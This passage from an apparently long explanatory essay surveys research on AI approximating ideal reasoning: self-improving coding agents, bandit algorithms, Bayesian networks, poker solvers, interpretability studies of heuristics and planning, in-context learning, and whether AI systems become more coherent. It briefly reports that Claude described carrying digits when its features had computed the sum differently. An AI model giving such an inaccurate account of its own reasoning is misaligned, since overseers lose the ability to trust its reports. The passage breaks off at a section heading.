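The Huxley machine reached 56.7% on SWE-bench with 2.38 times less computing time, while neither earlier system exceeded 53.3%. Wang and colleagues also proved that a machine could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew how good each agent's best descendant would eventually be. This supports the idea that moving back towards the ideal helped, though their theorem assumes that finding proofs takes no resources, which removes the main difficulty of the original. Unlike the Darwin machine, the Huxley machine can also stop testing an unpromising agent early, so the new score may not explain the whole gain.

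Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley machine's method of choosing agents and changed the evidence the agents see before editing their code. Instead of a single failure, an agent may compare its work on two tasks, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. Both machines made 24 modifications and ran 200 tests:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Huxley | Mendel |
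|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after development on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The difference in the first row is only three tasks out of 60, but the differences in the other two rows are harder to dismiss. In the last row, the Huxley agent did worse than the original on a benchmark it hadn't trained for. So a better approximation of the ideal rule for choosing agents left a lot of room for improvement elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues improved the agents by giving them more informative examples.

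The Darwin machine's procedure for proposing changes is fixed. If a second program were added to improve that procedure, the second program would be fixed too, which resembles the regress of deciding how to decide. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let each agent edit this procedure too. The new system matched the Darwin machine's gains on Polyglot and beat it on tasks outside programming, such as reviewing papers, but its designers say they haven't shown that improvement can continue without limit.

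### Exploration

A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown average payoffs must divide her plays between testing the machines and using the one that looks best. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem. A crude rule, ε-greedy, plays the machine with the best average so far, except for a fixed share of plays in which it picks at random. UCB1 adds a larger bonus to the average payoffs of machines she has rarely tried, then plays the machine with the highest total. (UCT uses the same formula to choose moves in its search tree; UCB1 sets *c* to √2.) For any payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected number of plays UCB1 wastes on worse machines grows only with the logarithm of the total number of plays. With ε-greedy, it grows in proportion to the total, because the random plays never stop.

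Volodymyr Kuleshov and Doina Precup compared these and other methods in simulations for *Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2014). In most settings, simple rules such as ε-greedy beat the algorithms with theoretical guarantees, often by a wide margin. UCB1 and its relatives did best when there were few machines and the payoffs were noisy.

A calculation with two machines shows how a rule without a guarantee can win. Suppose the average payoffs differ by 0.1 and individual payoffs vary little, so that ε-greedy quickly finds the better machine. If it plays at random 10% of the time, it picks the worse one on 5% of plays. These are the approximate numbers of plays on the worse machine:

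| Total plays | UCB1 | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 880 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 1,730 | 5,000 |

UCB1 has to work for any payoffs between 0 and 1, so it explores as if they were very noisy. Its guarantee starts to matter only after about 24,000 plays. A designer could also reduce the random plays over time. When Peter Auer and colleagues introduced UCB1 in 2002, they found that a well-tuned rule of this kind nearly always performed best in their experiments. The tuning requires some knowledge of the problem, which UCB1 doesn't need.

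UCB1 uses no prior, however, so it does not approximate an ideal reasoner. Thompson sampling comes closer. It draws a possible average payoff for each machine from the agent's current beliefs, then plays the machine with the highest draw. Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li found in 2011 that it was highly competitive with UCB methods in simulations and on data from online advertising and news recommendation. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to modify. Kuleshov and Precup's results therefore count against designing for the worst case more than against Bayesian reasoning.

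### How sure should a neural network be?

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging over all possible settings of its weights, in proportion to their probability given the data. Modern networks have millions of weights or more, so engineers must approximate this average. A common method, variational inference, replaces the true distribution over the weights with a simpler one. According to Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, simple versions of variational inference are overconfident, and the method favours models that are too simple for the data. The theorems that justify Bayesian inference also no longer apply once the inference is approximate.

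In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a simpler, non-Bayesian alternative. An engineer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. Suppose three networks put the probability that a photograph shows a dog at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it does show one. Their squared errors average 0.22, but the squared error of their average prediction is 0.16. Users can also treat disagreement among the networks as a sign that the prediction is uncertain. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared such methods in 2019 on data that increasingly differed from the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were often enough.

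Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported a more troubling result in 2020. They raised the Bayesian distribution over the weights to the power 1/*T*, where *T* = 1 leaves it unchanged. Predictions improved when they set *T* below 1, which makes the distribution narrower, or "colder". In the drug example with 25 patients and a prior centred on 0, the variance of the researcher's belief is 0.02, and setting *T* to 0.25 would reduce it to 0.005. She would keep the same estimate but be more confident than her prior and data justify. If her prior and model are right, this can't improve her predictions on average, so a benefit from cold distributions suggests that something is wrong with the model, the prior or the computation. Bruinsma and colleagues mention the usual bell-curve prior on the weights as one possible cause.

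Pavel Izmailov, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of fairly small networks much more accurately than engineers normally can. These networks predicted better than ensembles, and cooling brought little benefit. The benefit seen earlier came largely from data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which the Bayesian calculation hadn't properly accounted for. But the accurately sampled networks did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, where ensembles were more reliable.

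Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles are approximately Bayesian, because they average over several settings of the weights that explain the data well. The 2021 experiment partly supports them. The ensembles matched the predictions of the accurately sampled networks more closely than variational inference did, even though variational inference is the officially Bayesian method. However, ensembles aren't a principled approximation of the Bayesian answer, because adding more networks brings an ensemble closer to the average result of training, which may differ from the Bayesian average.

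### Where approximating the ideal won

In poker, approximating ideal play has clearly worked better. Early programs from the University of Alberta relied largely on hand-written rules and simulations. Later programs approximated a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only her own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses and the players alternate positions, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to any opponent.

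The programs find such strategies by playing against themselves and tracking regret, which is how much more each action would have earned. Suppose a player in rock, paper, scissors chooses rock and loses 1 point to paper. Paper would have earned 0, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have earned 1, so its regret is 2. She next plays each action with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R(a'), 0)}$$

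where *R* is the total regret so far. This gives paper a probability of one third and scissors two thirds. If both players keep using this rule, their average strategies converge on the equilibrium, which here means playing each action a third of the time. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended the method to games with many decisions and hidden cards, and called it counterfactual regret minimisation.

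Michael Bowling and colleagues solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, almost exactly (*Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, 2015). The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Against their strategy, a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of the big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em, a much larger game. It computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out more detailed solutions for situations that arose during play.

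The rules of poker are known exactly, so the programs didn't have to learn a model from data. Researchers could also define exactly how much a strategy loses to a perfect opponent, and in limit hold'em they could compute it. More computation brought this loss closer to its minimum, and they had a lot of computation. Partial approximations were not guaranteed to improve in this way. In 2009 Kevin Waugh and colleagues found that solving a more detailed simplification of a small poker game sometimes gave a strategy that was easier to beat, which is another case of the theory of second best.

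Bruinsma and colleagues give similar conditions for Bayesian methods, which they say work well when people can put their knowledge into a detailed model, need to keep track of uncertainty, and can compute the result accurately. One of their examples is the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Analysts mapped where the wreckage was likely to be, using what they knew about the flight and which areas had already been searched without success. They also allowed for the possibility that the locator beacons had failed. In 2011 searchers found the wreckage within about a week of starting to follow the new map.

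AI systems don't always need an exact target. In six-player poker, unlike the two-player game, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player won't lose, and finding an equilibrium is hard. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus still beat professionals at it in 2019, using regret-based self-play and limited search. The method had been derived for two-player games, and researchers had to establish by experiment that it worked with six players.

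### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that these programs later lost to general methods that could use more computing power. He named search and learning as the two methods that scale this way. In chess, programs designed around human understanding lost to deep search. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical models trained on data.

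This was mainly a defeat for hand-written heuristics, since a trained network may contain many rules of thumb that nobody wrote. Sutton's argument concerns where a system's knowledge comes from, not whether the system approximates an ideal reasoner. A learned collection of heuristics can therefore pass his test where an exact Bayesian model built by experts may fail. DQN also passed, although its method is only partly derived from an ideal.

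The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful learning systems still contain a lot of human design. For example, engineers built image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, instead of making them learn this from data. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much such design matters with the vision transformer, a network with much less built-in knowledge of images. It was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable networks of the older design when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on up to 300 million. Built-in assumptions helped when data were scarce and became unnecessary as data grew, as in the contests between simple rules and regression.

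A designer who can't get more data or computing power may therefore still do best with hand-written rules, but other methods will probably outperform those rules if data and computing power become cheap.

### Learned guesses and exact checks

Many of the strongest AI systems of 2026 combine a neural network that proposes what to try with a search and a reliable check that rejects the network's mistakes. Because the network narrows the options, the system does not have to search through every possibility. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a network proposes steps in a proof, a search explores their consequences, and the proof-checking language Lean accepts only proofs in which every step follows.

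With enough attempts, an exact check turns a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct proof, and the check identifies it. A slightly unreliable check is much less useful when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 is right and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about eleven of every 1,000 attempts pass, and only one of them is correct. As with the optimizer's curse, trying more candidates also produces more errors that pass the check.

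People can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how a network found it or whether the network's reasoning resembles ideal reasoning. They still have to make sure that the formal statement in Lean expresses the theorem they meant.

Learned guesses also make the Gödel machine's proof search more practical, because they can lead to proofs that an exhaustive search would never reach. But a proof that a new testing tool will help a coding agent needs true premises about how the language model will respond to the tool. Lean can check whether the conclusion follows from those premises, but someone still has to run tests to find out whether the premises are true.

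## Do trained neural networks use rules of thumb or general algorithms?

Most tasks have no exact check like Lean's, so whether people can rely on a network in a new situation depends on how it gets its answers. A network that has learned a general algorithm for addition should add unfamiliar numbers correctly, while one that has learned many rules of thumb may fail on numbers the rules don't cover. The two can give identical answers on familiar inputs, as the driver's rule of thumb and an ideal reasoner's calculation did during the roadworks.

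### How researchers tell the difference

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to extract specific information from these activations. If a probe can predict the move a chess network will make after its next one, the activations contain information about that later move.

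Reading information from a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's later outputs, even though counting in twos requires no planning.

Researchers therefore also alter the activations and see whether the output changes. In ablation, they set some activations to zero or to an average value. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, such as "21 + 17 =", and copy some of the resulting activations into a run on another, such as "226 − 68 =". If the answer changes, it depends on information in those activations. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a chosen pattern of activations.

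Researchers can also test a network on unfamiliar inputs or train it briefly on a new task. These tests show how far its abilities extend, but not which mechanism produces them.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text) copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to account for most of the model's accuracy.

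Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features of a single number, such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these.

A language model gives each possible answer a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, from 0 to 999, and three rules: the answer is between 150 and 180, it is between 140 and 160, and it ends in 8. Each rule adds 5 points to the score of every number that fits it. None of these rules can compute 158 alone, but their scores add up.

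| Numbers | Rules they fit | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | 3 | 91.5% |
| 13 others, such as 157 and 168 | 2 | 8.0% |
| 123 others | 1 | 0.5% |
| The remaining 863 | 0 | under 0.1% |

The first rule alone would give 158 a probability of less than 3%.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that fit a prompt lowered accuracy much more. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But on the prompts it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

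These models read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard for them to use the digit-by-digit method children learn. Nikankin and colleagues note that models reading each digit separately might work differently.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to one recognisable concept. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not how the features had produced it.

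A partial rule can still apply widely. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995.

Evidence that a model uses heuristics also doesn't rule out a general algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model may contain both heuristics and an exact computation for the same task.

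### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of their variation. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

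Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. Even after further training on examples of the correct forces, the network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for simple equations to find the law its predictions implied. They got a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

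Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones, but when trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. The incorrect boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The original training had rewarded the networks for predicting moves, which didn't require telling such boards apart.

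Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had learned separate heuristics for each task. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the orbit results. In the original experiment, each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols. The network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make it more robust.

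What this network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction when the time step Δ*t* is short:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\, \frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

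The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull, whose strength depends on the constant *GM*. The network with 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

So the missing law doesn't by itself show that a network relies on piecemeal heuristics. Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure for predicting orbits, and Johannes Kepler used it decades before Newton explained the orbits. But Liu and colleagues used simpler simulations, so their result doesn't show that the original network fitted ellipses.

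### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Chess engines usually search through possible sequences of moves, but a network can play well without this search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained such a network for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes that network's strength as arguably approaching grandmaster level. Its results alone don't show whether it has learned an enormous number of rules about positions or calculates future moves internally.

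Jenner and colleagues studied the internal workings of a network of similar design and strength from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines the network with search, but they used the network without search. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

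The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each puzzle to change the best move, then copied activations from the altered position into the original. When they did this on the destination square of White's next move (h4 in the example), the network became much less likely to choose the correct first move. In one layer, the average effect was equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

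They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing one number in this head, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could predict the later move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

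The puzzles were chosen to require calculation, so these results show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not how often. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does so varies greatly with the position.

The network sometimes finds the best move but doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output didn't, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of these "forgotten" puzzles led to a forced checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism was still working, but the last layers favoured safe moves,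 and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The network therefore contains both a general procedure and rules of thumb that sometimes override it.

Researchers have found clearer planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned the game from rewards, without a built-in world model or search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) located the network's plans in its activations and showed that altering the plans changed its behaviour. The network began to benefit from extra computation around the time these plans emerged in training.

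In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a network plans. It has a set of activations for each direction, and a high value at a square means a box there will go in that direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it. The connections that extend the paths encode how each push changes a box's position. The network has therefore learned part of a world model, though its training only rewarded solving puzzles.

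### Planning ahead in language models

The Transformer Circuits Thread study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, although it writes one word at a time and could in principle wait until the end of the line to choose. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

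Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also to choose earlier words that prepare for it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest consistently got such sentences right. Suppressing its features for the planned word made it choose "an" less often.

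The same models planned little when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger models switch to a new rhyme by steering them at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better than the original words had. Their evidence suggests that models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks rather than a general one, starting with those that reduce training error most.

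*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. But patching the activations there substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded up to 63% of the time. The other models kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote the second. Probes alone would have suggested planning in all three families.

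The most capable systems of 2026 may plan more than these models do. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning, because the text supplies the correct next word even after a model makes a bad prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own earlier words, so poor planning hurts its performance more.

### When networks predict like a Bayesian

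Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changes to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. As with TabPFN, training on many tasks pushes a network towards Bayesian prediction, with the mix of training tasks as the prior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states a theorem that the Bayesian predictor has a lower average error than any other, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will learn that predictor.

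Raventós and colleagues tested how close networks get in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task had its own hidden weights *w* for a linear formula. The prompt contained examples of inputs *X* and outputs *y*, and the network had to predict the next output. If training includes *M* tasks with weights *w*₁ to *w*_M, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the Bayesian estimate is

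$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, e^{-\|y - Xw_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-\|y - Xw_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This estimate is an average of the weights used in the training tasks, with those that fit the examples better counting more. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched the estimate and couldn't solve new tasks, while networks trained on many more departed from it and could solve new tasks. In a set of smaller networks, this change happened at about 2,900 training tasks.

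A one-dimensional case shows why the departure helps. Suppose the training tasks are lines with slopes 1 and 2, and a new task has slope 3. As examples accumulate, the Bayesian estimate settles on 2. Ridge regression instead starts from a bell-curve prior over all slopes. If the prior is centred on 0, the prior and the noise both have variance 1, and every input is 1, its estimate averages 2.73 after ten examples and keeps approaching 3.

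With diverse training, the networks in the experiment behaved much like ridge regression. Ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a broader prior, so the networks were "non-Bayesian" only relative to the tasks they had trained on. The broader prior did better on new tasks, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem concerns average error on tasks drawn from the training distribution.

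*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains when each strategy appears. A memorizing predictor relies on the training tasks, while a generalizing predictor works for the whole family of tasks. Memorizing predicts the training tasks better but is more complex, because the network has to store them all. Suppose storing a task takes 100 bits and memorizing saves 0.01 bits per training example. With 64 tasks, the savings match the storage after 640,000 examples, but with 2,900 tasks this takes 29 million. The saving per example also shrinks as the number of tasks grows, which delays the switch to memorizing further. Networks can therefore generalize early in training and switch to memorizing if training continues long enough.

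Large language models show a mixture of Bayesian and non-Bayesian behaviour. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states, which have to be inferred from the sequence, as a driver might infer roadworks from daily traffic. Probes of the models' activations explained 83 to 99% of the variation in the correct Bayesian probabilities of the hidden states. Patching and steering experiments indicated that the models used this information for their predictions.

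Other tests find departures from Bayes' rule. Under this rule, an agent can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. For example, the driver's 20% estimate of the chance of a jam rises when she sees brake lights and falls when she doesn't, but still averages 20% over all mornings. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found that language models violate a condition of this kind.

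Two studies from the summer of 2026 included frontier models. In one, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), models had to predict the outputs of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 15. The function might be an involution, which undoes itself, so if 3 maps to 7, then 7 maps to 3. The frontier models' predictions became more certain with more examples, and their implied beliefs about the type of function moved in the right direction. A small network was 55 times better calibrated, but the comparison favoured it because it had been trained on exactly these problems and the researchers could only estimate the frontier models' probabilities from limited outputs.

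*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested 105 model configurations, with accuracy as high as 92%. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the Bayesian ones. As the models saw more evidence, they lost one previously solved task for every two they solved. The Bayesian predictor lost one for every nine, and always recovered it. The researchers did not tell the models which prior they had used, so some of the difference between the models' probabilities and the Bayesian ones could come from a different prior. Even so, a model can be right most of the time without weighing evidence as an ideal reasoner would.

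### What a general agent must encode

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must encode an accurate world model. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. They also require that, for every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of achieving it is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

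The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the highway has a 20% chance of a jam each morning. The agent succeeds if it turns left now and then sees at most *k* jams in the next 100 mornings, or if it turns right now and then sees more than *k*. An agent that always picks the more likely option turns right when *k* is 19 or less and left when *k* is 20 or more. An observer who repeats the test with different values of *k* can therefore infer that the agent acts as if the chance of a jam were 20%.

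Even if the agent only needs to achieve half of the best possible chance of success, it must still switch between 18 and 22, so the observer's estimate is off by at most two percentage points. The length of the goal matters more than how close the agent is to perfect. If the goal covers only one morning, the agent's choice shows only that a jam is less likely than not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

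An agent "contains" a world model in this sense if an observer could reconstruct one from its behaviour. The theorem applies however the agent produces that behaviour. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and situation would count, and so would a large enough collection of heuristics. The theorem therefore allows agents that work by rules of thumb, and rules out only those that are competent at many long-term goals but encode nothing accurate about their environment.

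It also doesn't imply that the agent has a single utility function. The goals come from outside, and the agent must be equally able to pursue opposite ones, such as seeing few jams and seeing many. The observer recovers the probabilities, *P*, in the expected utility formula, but not the values, *u*. An agent with any preferences could use the same world model, and so could one that just follows instructions.

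The theorem applies only to agents that can handle many goals. It is therefore compatible with AIQI, which pursues a single reward and can come close to optimal behaviour without a world model. The orbit network also had only one task, predicting positions, so the theorem does not require it to contain Newton's law.

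## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

An agent that can achieve many different goals must encode an accurate world model, but it doesn't need a goal of its own. Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that highly capable systems will have their own goal and pursue it single-mindedly. Researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems are becoming more like this, and the results depend heavily on how they define coherence.

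### The hot mess conjecture

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He observed that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage their own plans.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among AI models, living things and organisations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

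Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot study of subjective judgments. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. He also suggested that people may understand less of what a crow does than of what a sea anemone does, and mistake their own confusion for incoherence in the crow.

The list of organisations raises another problem. Suppose organisations become famous by being either unusually clever or unusually well coordinated. Among famous organisations, the less clever ones will then tend to be the well-coordinated ones, even if the two traits are unrelated in general.

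Even if the conjecture is true, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein estimated an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability doubles while that share falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness rises by half.

### Four meanings of coherence

The survey asked raters how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, and also how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first question because it does only one thing. A person who skilfully pursues many different aims does badly on the first but well on the second. In debates about AI, "coherence" can mean at least four things:

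1. Repeatable answers: the agent responds in the same way each time it faces the same question.
2. Consistent preferences: the agent's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.
3. Persistence: the agent keeps working effectively on a long task until it is finished.
4. One goal across tasks: the same aim guides the agent's behaviour in everything it does.

A program that answers 0 to every question gives repeatable answers but has no goal. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good roads has consistent preferences, but her choices aren't repeatable. A good builder works steadily for months on each house, though every client wants a different one.

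AI systems have clearly become more persistent. The evidence is mixed on whether their answers have become more repeatable and their preferences more consistent, and there is little sign so far that they pursue a single goal across tasks.

### Do models make the same mistake twice?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the conjecture on language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They divided each model's errors into bias and variance, as in the drug example. There, the variance came from drawing different samples of patients. Here, it comes from giving the same trained model the same question many times. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

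$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

The sums run over all the questions *i*. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1 and the model can answer 0 or 1. With squared errors, the measure works out as follows:

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
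| 0 and 1 equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 on 90% of attempts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 on 99% of attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the average answer is 0.5. This is 0.5 away from the target, so the squared bias is 0.25. Each answer also differs from the average by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25.

For a single question of this kind, error-incoherence always equals the share of right answers. For a set of questions, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a success on another attempt. A score near 0 means the model fails on the same questions every time, and a score near 1 means it usually gets a failed question right when it tries again.

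Hägele and colleagues used squared errors for programming tasks, where each software test either passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version, but squared errors gave similar patterns. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on real software problems. Each model attempted each question or problem at least 30 times. These were frontier models in the summer of 2025, but newer ones have since far surpassed them.

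On every type of task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied much more.

Instructing a model to reason for longer, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The variable errors came from attempts that ran long without that instruction, perhaps because the model had got lost.

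### Larger models on easy and hard questions

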